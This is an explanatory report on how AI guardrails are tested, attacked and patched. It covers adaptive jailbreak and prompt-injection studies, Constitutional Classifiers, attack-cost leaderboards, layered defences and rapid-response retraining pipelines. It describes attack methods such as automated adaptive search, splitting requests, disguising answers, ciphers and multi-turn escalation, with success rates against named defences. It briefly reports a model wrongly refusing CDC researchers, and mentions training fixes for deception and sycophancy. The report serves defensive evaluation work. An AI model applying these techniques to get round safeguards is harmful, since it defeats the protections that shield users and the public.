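The problem seems to be common in alignment training, which tries to give a model the values and behaviour its developers want. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, is also concerned that tests that rely on a model's replies and written reasoning will catch less over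 time, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team is working on ways to monitor models' internal activations directly.

Some fixes do work beyond the tests used to develop them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, had AI systems devise training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The systems tried to improve scores on several public safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods also reduced failures on a test the systems had not targeted, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Targeting several tests at once probably helped, since a trick that beats one test is less likely to beat them all. The researchers could tell that the fixes generalised only because they had held other tests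 back.

### How laboratories test small changes

Anthropic has published the most specific rules for small changes, after three such changes made its coding assistant worse in the spring of 2026. One of them, a system prompt line that limited the length of replies, caused the 3% drop that Anthropic's first tests missed. InfoQ (2026) mentions an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, a user who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

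A drop of that size is hard to detect. If the patched model solved 67% of coding tasks instead of 70%, testers would need to run each version on about 3,800 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

Another of the three changes had a bug that ordinary software tests missed. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The update had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by the company's own staff. But the bug affected only these idle sessions, and two unrelated experiments made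 it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the coding assistant's system prompt, and continue its ablations. Changes that might make the assistant less capable will also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", limited use that gives slow-developing problems time to appear. More of its staff will use the public version. These rules are sensible but concern the quality of one product. Anthropic's post doesn't extend them to safety filters or explain what happens when a change can't wait for a soak period.

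OpenAI's reports cover new versions of its models. An urgent edit to the system prompt is a different kind of change, and neither company appears to publish a minimum test, sample size or pass mark for such edits. Comparable rules from Google, Meta or xAI are at least as hard to find.

The shop also rents its model, so the supplier can't run its tests with the shop's own system prompt and order records. If the supplier changes a filter overnight, the shop may first hear about it from customers. The shop's engineers can at least keep their test questions, including the one about the scarf, and run them every morning.

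## Can a guardrail survive attackers who adapt to it?

A thief who wants addresses from the shop's assistant will write his own requests instead of using the engineers' 200 test requests. When the assistant refuses, he will read the refusal, change something and try again. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one revised in response to the particular defence it faces. Many guardrails that do well on ordinary tests fail against adaptive attacks.

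### Why known attacks measure the past

Developers often test a guardrail on a fixed collection of prompts that worked against some earlier model. These collections become outdated. Companies block attacks that circulate widely, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) adapted public jailbreaks for its tests instead of copying them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) dropped two well-known collections because their prompts succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time against models with no added defence. A guardrail that did nothing would have scored close to perfect on them.

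Attacks also tend to work best on the system they were written for. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten defended versions of the model Qwen and replayed each one once against Llama, behind the same defence. Only 7% worked. Someone who tested the Llama system with those attacks would learn very little about what an attacker could do by targeting it directly.

Security engineers assume that the opponent knows how the defence works, a principle the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. They do so because designs leak and attackers can learn a lot about a system from what it refuses. For example, newspapers reported ChatGPT's list of blocked names within days.

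Researchers in image recognition found that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Others proposed defences, many of which looked strong against fixed or weak attacks. But variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at the top conferences, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacks in a single 2017 paper got past ten methods for detecting altered images. Training classifiers on a fixed set of altered pictures also failed. Training gave real protection when a program kept searching for new alterations that fooled the model as it learned, but only against the kinds of alteration used. For images, a short program could find these attacks with little computation and better than any person. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often beat them, so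 a serious test needs both automated and human attackers.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three change the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after any untrusted material. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The last two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One, MELON, runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions.

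In each automated attack, a program proposed candidate attacks, ran them against the defended model, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to propose the next batch. For some defences, the program generated candidates with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for successful attacks. For others, it used an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising candidates. More than 500 people also attacked defences in an online competition.

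Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompt-based defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which relies on training. Adaptive attacks gave very different results.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
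| Prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

The two figures for MELON give a rough estimate of how much hiding its design helped. The attack success rate was 19 percentage points lower when the design was hidden, but three quarters of the attacks still worked.

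The filters failed partly because many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. A filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many legitimate messages.

On a subset of the tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human figure is for the whole group, counting a defence as broken if any participant got through. That standard is about right for a public chatbot, since one person can post a working jailbreak for everyone else, but it is harsh for comparing a person with a program.

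The percentages in the table aren't a ranking, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on roughly the task its inventors had used and picked the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They also gave the attacker a lot of help. Their program for attacking filters received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a chatbot user never sees, and they put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They concede that filters are easy to add and can stop "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", which makes them useful as one part of a larger defence.

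### Ten attempts on a home computer

That concession matters because most attackers are unsophisticated. The people who asked Grok for bikini pictures didn't use reinforcement learning to get them. If a guardrail turns a ten-minute job into a week's work, most of them will give up, so a defence that a well-funded laboratory can break may still prevent nearly all the harm. On this view, the 90% figures describe a threat that few operators face.

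Bayoumi and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, a small, freely available language model that wrote a prompt, read the reply and tried again, up to ten times. It ran on one consumer graphics card and took about four minutes for each of 300 harmful goals. They tested it against two small models under four conditions: no defence, a reminder to refuse harmful requests, Spotlighting, and a layered defence. The layered defence combined the reminder with Spotlighting, then had the model reread its reply in a fresh context and replaced the reply with a refusal if it looked harmful.

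| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

An attacker doesn't need much of a budget and apparently doesn't need much feedback either. On a sample of 100 goals, Bayoumi and colleagues hid Qwen's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still beat the layered defence on 41 goals, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, a difference that could be due to chance.

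Repeated attempts alone could explain the whole rise. If every goal had a 9.7% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.903¹⁰). The actual figure was lower, at 45%, presumably because some goals are much harder and trying again doesn't help with those.

The fixed prompts were also a poor guide to which defence to choose. On Llama, they showed almost no difference between the reminder and Spotlighting, but with ten attempts Spotlighting failed nearly twice as often as the reminder. This is mildly encouraging for the shop, because its sentence is a kind of reminder.

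The defences still helped. On Llama, the layered defence cut the success rate to about a fifth of the undefended rate on fixed prompts and to about a quarter with ten attempts, so most of its protection remained. On Qwen, the same defence cut the rate to under a third of the undefended rate on fixed prompts, but only to about 60% with ten attempts. The final check relies on the model's own judgement of what is harmful, and Qwen seems worse at this.

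Both of these are small models with simple defences, but larger commercial ones show a similar pattern. Cisco, the networking company, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 closed models. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4, but it fell for three Amazon models. In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had needed no more than five turns to get information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak.

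### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to make a guardrail too laborious to beat. They filter what goes into Claude and what comes out. The developers first write a set of rules, which they call a constitution, that allows some content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbids other content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generates example conversations from the rules, and the developers train the filters on these and on translated, paraphrased and disguised versions. The output filter rescores the reply at each token, so it can stop an answer halfway through.

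Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, designed their filters to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions on a dangerous subject. This is a narrower goal than preventing every forbidden answer. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions and can't tell when one is wrong, so a method that works only occasionally isn't much use. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the shop, because the thief needs only one address.

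Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version by getting it to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered payments of up to $15,000. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the reply.

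That early version also refused too many harmless requests to work as a product. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, in which participants tried to get past Claude's guardrails and make it answer questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Within a week, four teams had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

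#### The 2026 version

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking the older filters and found two general weaknesses (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). An attacker could split a request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. The older output filter checked the answer without the question, so it was unlikely to catch a disguised answer. The new filter checks the question and answer together.

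Running a large filter on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the system first runs a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations. The probe adds little compute because the model has to produce those activations anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system combines their two scores. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would block 5,000 of them, including any blocked by mistake, compared with about 100,000 for the hypothetical filter in the earlier example.

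Red-teamers, people hired to test a system by attacking it, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call a weakness serious if an attack using it gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testing of the older filters found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts.

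This is a good result, but it rests on very few events. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. An intermediate version had five in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate 198,000 attempts would reveal one or none almost half the time. So the tests are fairly good evidence that the new system is stronger than the first generation, but almost no evidence that it is stronger than the intermediate version. Its much lower cost and refusal rate are more certain.

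The intermediate version also shows that a test like this can miss jailbreaks. Nobody in the paid programme found one that got every question answered, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The price of an attack

If every guardrail breaks eventually, the time or money it takes to break one is a more useful measure than whether it breaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long.

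The ten-minute attack was quick because someone had already published the method. The second attack required a new method, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer. The first attacker has to develop the method, but once it is public, others can use it with almost no effort, at least until the operator retrains the filter to catch it.

The protection is also narrow. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The gap reflects where companies have put the most work. More capable models aren't noticeably harder to jailbreak in general, since differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack.

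Seven hours is less than a working day, so it won't stop a determined group. The institute argues for making attacks harder because strong safeguards on the best models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes easy for everyone to get. Governments and others can use the delay to prepare.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, puts the cost in dollars. The basic idea is simple. If each candidate attack costs c to test and a share q of candidates work, then an attacker searching at random will spend on average

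expected cost = c / q

Timm and colleagues, who did the testing, also corrected for near-duplicate attacks. A search that finds no successful attack still gives a lower bound on the effort an attacker needs. If none of 1,000 candidates succeeds, then by the rule of three q, the chance that a candidate succeeds, is probably below about 0.3%.

The candidate attacks were built from 67 known techniques, combined either at random or by one experienced red-teamer. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as explosives or cyberattacks. The figures are from July 2026.

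| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is the best argument in this debate for guardrails, even breakable ones. All four models faced the same attacks, and finding a universal jailbreak at random would cost at least 50 times as much on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than 200 times as much as on Grok 4.5.

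But Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of this first version because searching against the live model is too expensive to repeat across so many goals. They note that adaptive attacks can work where fixed ones stall. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The $14,000 is therefore a minimum for one way of searching, and someone using another might pay less.

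A blocked attacker can also switch to another model, so when several models have the knowledge the attacker wants, getting it is only as hard as breaking the weakest model's guardrail. A company that makes its own guardrail harder to break protects its own users and data, but it prevents less misuse than its tests suggest until its competitors do the same.

### When layers help

Most companies respond to all this by putting several guardrails in a row. Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the errors go together, with a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

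0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both and the second filter adds nothing. Two filters trained on the same examples could easily be closer to 10% than to 5.5%.

Even 1% is an average over some set of attacks, and an attacker can go outside that set, trying new wordings until one fools both filters. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a layered defense that stopped every standard attack on a collection of highly dangerous requests. When the researchers targeted the layers in turn, 71% got through, though this was still less than got through with no layers.

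Bayoumi and colleagues have some evidence on which layers are worth adding. On Qwen's fixed prompts, Spotlighting alone let through 20.3% of attacks, and adding the reminder lowered this only to 18.3%. The figure would have been about 14% if the reminder had worked as well on attacks that got past Spotlighting as on attacks in general. Both defences ask the model to follow an instruction while it reads the attacker's text, so an attack that gets the model to ignore one instruction has a good chance of getting it to ignore the other. Checking the reply brought the rate down to 9.7%, because the check runs in a separate context without the attacker's message.

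They also point out that 73% of the goals that succeeded against Spotlighting in the adaptive test succeeded against the reminder too. But the reminder failed on 60.3% of all goals, so about 60% would have overlapped by chance, which makes this weaker evidence than the fixed-prompt comparison.

Anthropic's probe adds protection for a similar reason. It uses the model's activations, while the larger filter uses the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and filter's scores agreed less than those of two text filters, and that combining the probe with the filter stopped more attacks than combining the two text filters.

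Layers can also fail because of how they are connected. In Bayoumi and colleagues' first design, a classifier checked each message and turned on the other defences only if the message seemed risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks. Anthropic's system is connected in a similar way, and its larger filter never checks what the probe lets through. In an earlier version, the developers dealt with this by setting the first filter to flag the vast majority of known attacks, accepting that it would also send on a lot of harmless traffic. This may not work for attacks the developers don't know about.

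Extra layers also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of safe questions written to sound dangerous, the layered defence raised wrongful refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of these came from the changes to the prompt, while the check on the reply caused only 16 of the 49 refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. An operator might therefore do better to keep that check and use just one of the prompt defences, though nobody seems to have tested this combination. None of these layers limits what happens after an attack succeeds, which is what engineering fixes are for.

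### What a developer may claim

A developer who has tested a guardrail can usually make an honest claim about it, but the claim has to match the test.

| Test | A fair claim afterwards | What would be going too far |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the reported prompt | "This prompt failed in all 59 runs" | "We have fixed the problem" |
| Run a fixed set of known attacks | "2% of these attacks worked in July" | "98% of attacks fail" |
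| Let a program try ten times for each goal | "This attacker reached 12% of its goals in ten attempts" | "Attackers succeed 12% of the time" |
| Search at random and count the cost | "Finding a jailbreak this way costs at least $14,000" | "Breaking this model costs $14,000" |
| Pay experts who know the design | "They found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" | "No universal jailbreak exists" |

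Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. A guardrail that fails against old public attacks is weak. A good result is less conclusive because, as Nasr and colleagues write, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried, what they knew about the defence and whether they wanted to break it. Developers testing their own patch the night before a release have little time to attack it and little reason to want to break it.

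The shop can't hire 400 red-teamers, but it could give one engineer who didn't write the patch the exact wording of the new sentence, an afternoon to attack it, and a small prize for every address she gets the system to reveal. If she gets none, the shop can say that one person who knew the defence tried for an afternoon and failed, which is more than most operators say about a patch.

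## Can fast patching be made reliable?

Even if attackers can eventually get past any guardrail, an operator can limit the harm by spotting each new attack early and blocking it quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI described a "rapid response loop" for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. OpenAI had found a new class of prompt injection through its own automated attacks, so it trained a new model to resist such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around the model. It expects to keep doing this because it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (company post, quoted in Fortune, 2025).

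Anthropic has a similar plan for stopping people from getting help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but a deeper flaw may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. To find weaknesses, it runs stronger classifiers over past conversations, pays up to $26,000 for a reported jailbreak, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets.

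A guardrail also gets worse if nobody updates it. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month, and over the next nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week on labels it had generated itself, with no new human labels. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining cut misses from about 4% to 0.3%.

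Real attacks would probably be harder to keep up with. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 prompts on a website. The researchers sampled these prompts by popularity and combined them with different harmful questions, so the same prompts kept recurring. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector. A detector trained on its own classifications can't learn to catch an attack it has misclassified as harmless.

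### The Rapid Response experiment

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of patching jailbreaks quickly as an alternative to building a guardrail that never fails. They noted that people had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release, so they built a benchmark that measures how well a system blocks an attack after its operator has seen only a few examples.

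The benchmark uses six known jailbreaking strategies. One puts the harmful request in a cipher, for instance, and another works up to it over several messages. For each strategy, a language model takes the observed examples and writes up to 1,000 variants that use the same trick for other harmful purposes. The researchers compared five ways of making a patch from this material:

- Pattern rules: a model writes search patterns, and the system blocks any message that matches one.
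- A retrained filter: the operator trains the existing input filter further on the attacks, the variants and some harmless requests.
- A similarity classifier: software converts each message to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model sorts the lists into attacks and harmless requests.
- A filter with examples: the filter reads the five most similar known attacks before it judges a new message.
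- A defensive reminder: the system adds text to the user's message that reminds the model of its principles.

The retrained filter did best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, averaged over three models. On altered versions of the strategies, it cut the rate by 93.6%. Much of this reduction came from training on the generated variants. When the researchers trained the filter on the observed attacks alone, about 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they added all the variants.

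Pattern rules worked nearly as well on the original strategies, with a more than fifteenfold reduction after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered attacks. The original cipher attacks used shifted letters or number codes, while the altered ones used Morse code. Because a rule matches particular characters, one that looked for strings of numbers would miss the Morse code. A retrained filter might learn something broader, such as that a message is suspicious if it asks the model to decode a request and then carry it out.

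Peng and colleagues chose all the alterations in advance, which let them give every patch the same test. The alterations imitate an attacker who changes tactics after a patch, but they are not an adaptive attack. The 93.6% figure therefore measures how well the patch carried over to one planned change per strategy. Peng and colleagues left it to future research to study attackers who know how the system responds.

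The test for harmless use was also fairly easy. After retraining, the filter refused only slightly more requests from WildChat, the public collection of real chats. Few of those requests resemble a jailbreak, so the test would miss most of the damage that PatchBench measures. The filter had also trained on other WildChat requests, and Peng and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the good result.

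### How Sangfor updates its guardrail

Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, sells a guardrail that screens messages to and from other companies' language models. Since April 2026 it has updated this guardrail mainly with an automated pipeline called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Sangfor, describe the pipeline in detail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*.

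A round starts when the company's security staff confirm that the guardrail is missing something. They may learn of it from a customer, such as a bank whose users are getting help with gambling, or from their own attack exercises. Software also detects messages whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and alerts the staff once at least 30 form a group. The staff then write a description of the threat, including the line between harmful and acceptable requests, and attach at least 30 examples.

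Three language models use this description to generate roughly 4,000 training messages, half harmful and half harmless. For a new topic such as gambling, the harmless messages are borderline. One harmful example is a question about which staking system for a dice game is more scientific, and a harmless one is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. For a new disguise, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, the pipeline disguises harmless requests too, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block classical Chinese itself.

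Further models check the format and the labels. The current guardrail then judges each message eight times, and the pipeline keeps every message the guardrail got wrong or was unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. When Ming and colleagues left out the easy messages in the gambling round, the score on that threat fell by more than eight points. The pipeline then trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the data from all rounds so far. This keeps old threats in the training data and lets the company discard a bad round without carrying over any of its effects.

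The new guardrail must pass a release gate, which uses a measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 100 × 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful messages the guardrail blocks, FP is the number of harmless messages it blocks, and FN is the number of harmful messages it lets through. A perfect guardrail scores 100. If a test has 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages and the guardrail makes 25 mistakes of each kind, it scores 95.

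Sangfor releases the new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the round goes back to the generating models. Anything in between gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed attacks more than false blocks. After a second failure, people take over.

| Step | Hours |
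|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare the examples | 2 |
| Models generate the training messages | 5 |
| Models check and select them | 3 |
| Training | 6 |
| Extra training, if the gate requires it | 8 |

A round of the pipeline takes 16 to 24 hours, while Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. In its first two months, the pipeline closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language that the generating models handled poorly, and the staff took over.

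A good update can also reduce over-refusal. The March version of the guardrail blocked 67% of the harmless role-play requests in Sangfor's test, such as a request to speak as a Roman fire chief. After the role-play round, it blocked 1.7%.

### What the gate can miss

Sangfor evaluated its own product and counted a threat as "closed" when the guardrail passed the company's gate on the company's test messages. Ming and colleagues report scores for six of the 15 threats and have published those test sets, which helps. The hours start when staff begin confirming a threat, so they exclude any time it went unnoticed.

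Ming and colleagues added three tests built from published jailbreaking methods, and the final guardrail's F1 scores on them were between 92 and 97. These scores overstate the share of attacks caught, because the tests contain no harmless messages that the guardrail could wrongly block. In that case, the share caught is F1 / (200 − F1), so a score of 92.36 means the guardrail missed about 14% of the attacks.

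An F1 score also depends on what share of the test messages are harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example of a chatbot's traffic, a guardrail with the same error rates as the one that scored 95 would score 0.4. The score on real traffic should be much better, because Sangfor's harmless test messages are unusually hard cases. But the gate sets no limit on false blocks in everyday traffic, and one of its tests has only 56 harmless messages. A guardrail that blocked none of those could still wrongly block about 5% of such messages.

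Small losses could also add up, because the gate compares each version only with the one before. The score on a threat could start at 95 after the first round, lose five points in each of the next five rounds, and end at 70 without failing the gate. This didn't happen in the published rounds. The score on classical Chinese fell only from 96.65 after the round that addressed it to 96.24 five rounds later, probably because each new version trained on all the old data. Sangfor could prevent this problem by comparing each version's score on a threat with the best earlier score on that threat.

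The biggest gap is that Ming and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the updated guardrail. Other developers have built an adaptive attacker into training. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a program that collects jailbreak strategies, attacks the current guardrail, and learns which strategy to try after a failure. The guardrail then trains on those attacks before the next round. Sangfor could add a similar attacker as a final check before release, which would take some extra hours.

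### Threats that look ordinary

An update process can respond only to attacks it detects. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that flags messages that are statistically unusual compared with its training data, treats them as attacks, and trains on them immediately, without human review. Yang and colleagues tested it on ten known jailbreaking methods and found that it typically reached its best result on a method after training on two examples.

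Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. It never adapted to two of them because they were written in plain sentences with no unusual wording. One involved false claims about which country a place belongs to. The other involved dangerous safety advice, such as turning on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. The table gives F1 scores.

| Threat | Sangfor before | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor after six rounds |
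|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 18.8 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.1 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| Requests written as equations | 58.0 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

Ming and colleagues, who made this comparison, are AdaptiveGuard's competitors. Yang and colleagues also designed AdaptiveGuard to catch jailbreaks, not new kinds of harmful content. Still, the failure follows from AdaptiveGuard's design. On the four threats it did react to, it flagged only 20–60% of the messages, and Ming and colleagues trained it on the rest anyway.

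A detector of unusual messages can also flag harmless ones. Yang and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard only on jailbreaks that it had correctly flagged, although their figures imply that it also flagged about 3% of ordinary prompts. In real use, it would have learned to treat those as attacks too. One of the ten jailbreak methods was to translate a harmful request into Zulu. AdaptiveGuard learned to block these requests, but nobody tested whether it would still allow a harmless question in Zulu. It was meant for companies like Transurban, a toll-road operator that worked on the project, and it shouldn't flag a driver's question about a bill just because the question is in Zulu.

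Piet and colleagues tried a way of finding new jailbreaks that doesn't depend on how they look. When a prompt has led to a harmful reply, their software replaces its harmful question with ten others and checks whether those get harmful replies too. If they do, the text around the question is probably a jailbreak. This method missed more attacks than the weekly retrained detector did, but it found some that the detector had missed. It wouldn't help with the gas-leak advice, which didn't involve a jailbreak.

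### Thirty days of patching

Whether to release a quick patch or wait for a better one depends on how much harm each option allows. Suppose an attack succeeds 100 times a day, starting on the day the operator notices it. After one day, the operator can release a stopgap that prevents 60% of these successes. After five days, it can release a better patch that prevents 95%. It can also release the stopgap first and then replace it with the better patch.

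| Plan | No patch in place | Stopgap in place | Better patch in place | Total over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 × 100 | | | 3,000 |
| Stopgap only | 1 × 100 | 29 × 40 | | 1,260 |
| Better patch only | 5 × 100 | | 25 × 5 | 625 |
| Stopgap, then better patch | 1 × 100 | 4 × 40 | 25 × 5 | 385 |

For the first 11 days, the stopgap alone allows less total harm than the better patch alone, but by the end of the month it has allowed twice as much. An operator that releases only the stopgap ends up with 1,260 harmful successes, compared with 385 if it had followed the stopgap with the better patch.

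Adding the stopgap to the better patch prevents 240 harmful successes over four days, or 60 a day. The stopgap is therefore worthwhile only if, while it is in place, it causes less harm each day than 60 harmful successes would. If the operator considers one harmful success as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, the limit is 60,000 wrongful refusals a day. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% would exceed that limit.

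The stopgap may also take engineers away from the better patch. Each day of delay adds 35 harmful successes, because 40 occur that day instead of 5. Even if the stopgap had no side effects, it would stop being worthwhile once it delayed the better patch by about a week.

### When speed doesn't help

The calculation starts when the operator notices the attack. If the attack had already been running for ten days, the last plan would leave 1,335 harmful successes over the 30 days instead of 385. Each day of earlier detection prevents 95 harmful successes, nearly three times as many as finishing the better patch a day sooner. A company that wants to respond faster may therefore gain more from improving its monitoring than its training pipeline. Monitoring matters most for attacks that leave no public trace, such as the theft of addresses through the shop's assistant.

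The table's figures also hold only if a patch keeps working. Suppose attackers find a way around the better patch five days after each release, and the operator starts again. The month then has three ten-day cycles with 285 harmful successes each, or 855 in all. That is more than twice the original figure but still far below 3,000. Speed is most useful in this case because the gain depends on how long each patch lasts compared with how long it takes to make.

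Anthropic's figures suggest that attackers could find new jailbreaks about as fast as the company can block them. Anthropic estimates that the four winners of its 2025 public challenge took an average of 50 hours to get past every level. That is just over six working days, and the company can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days. Automation may speed up attackers too. Anthropic reported that government testers had built a system that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one. In that case the testers told the company, which used the result to improve its safeguards.

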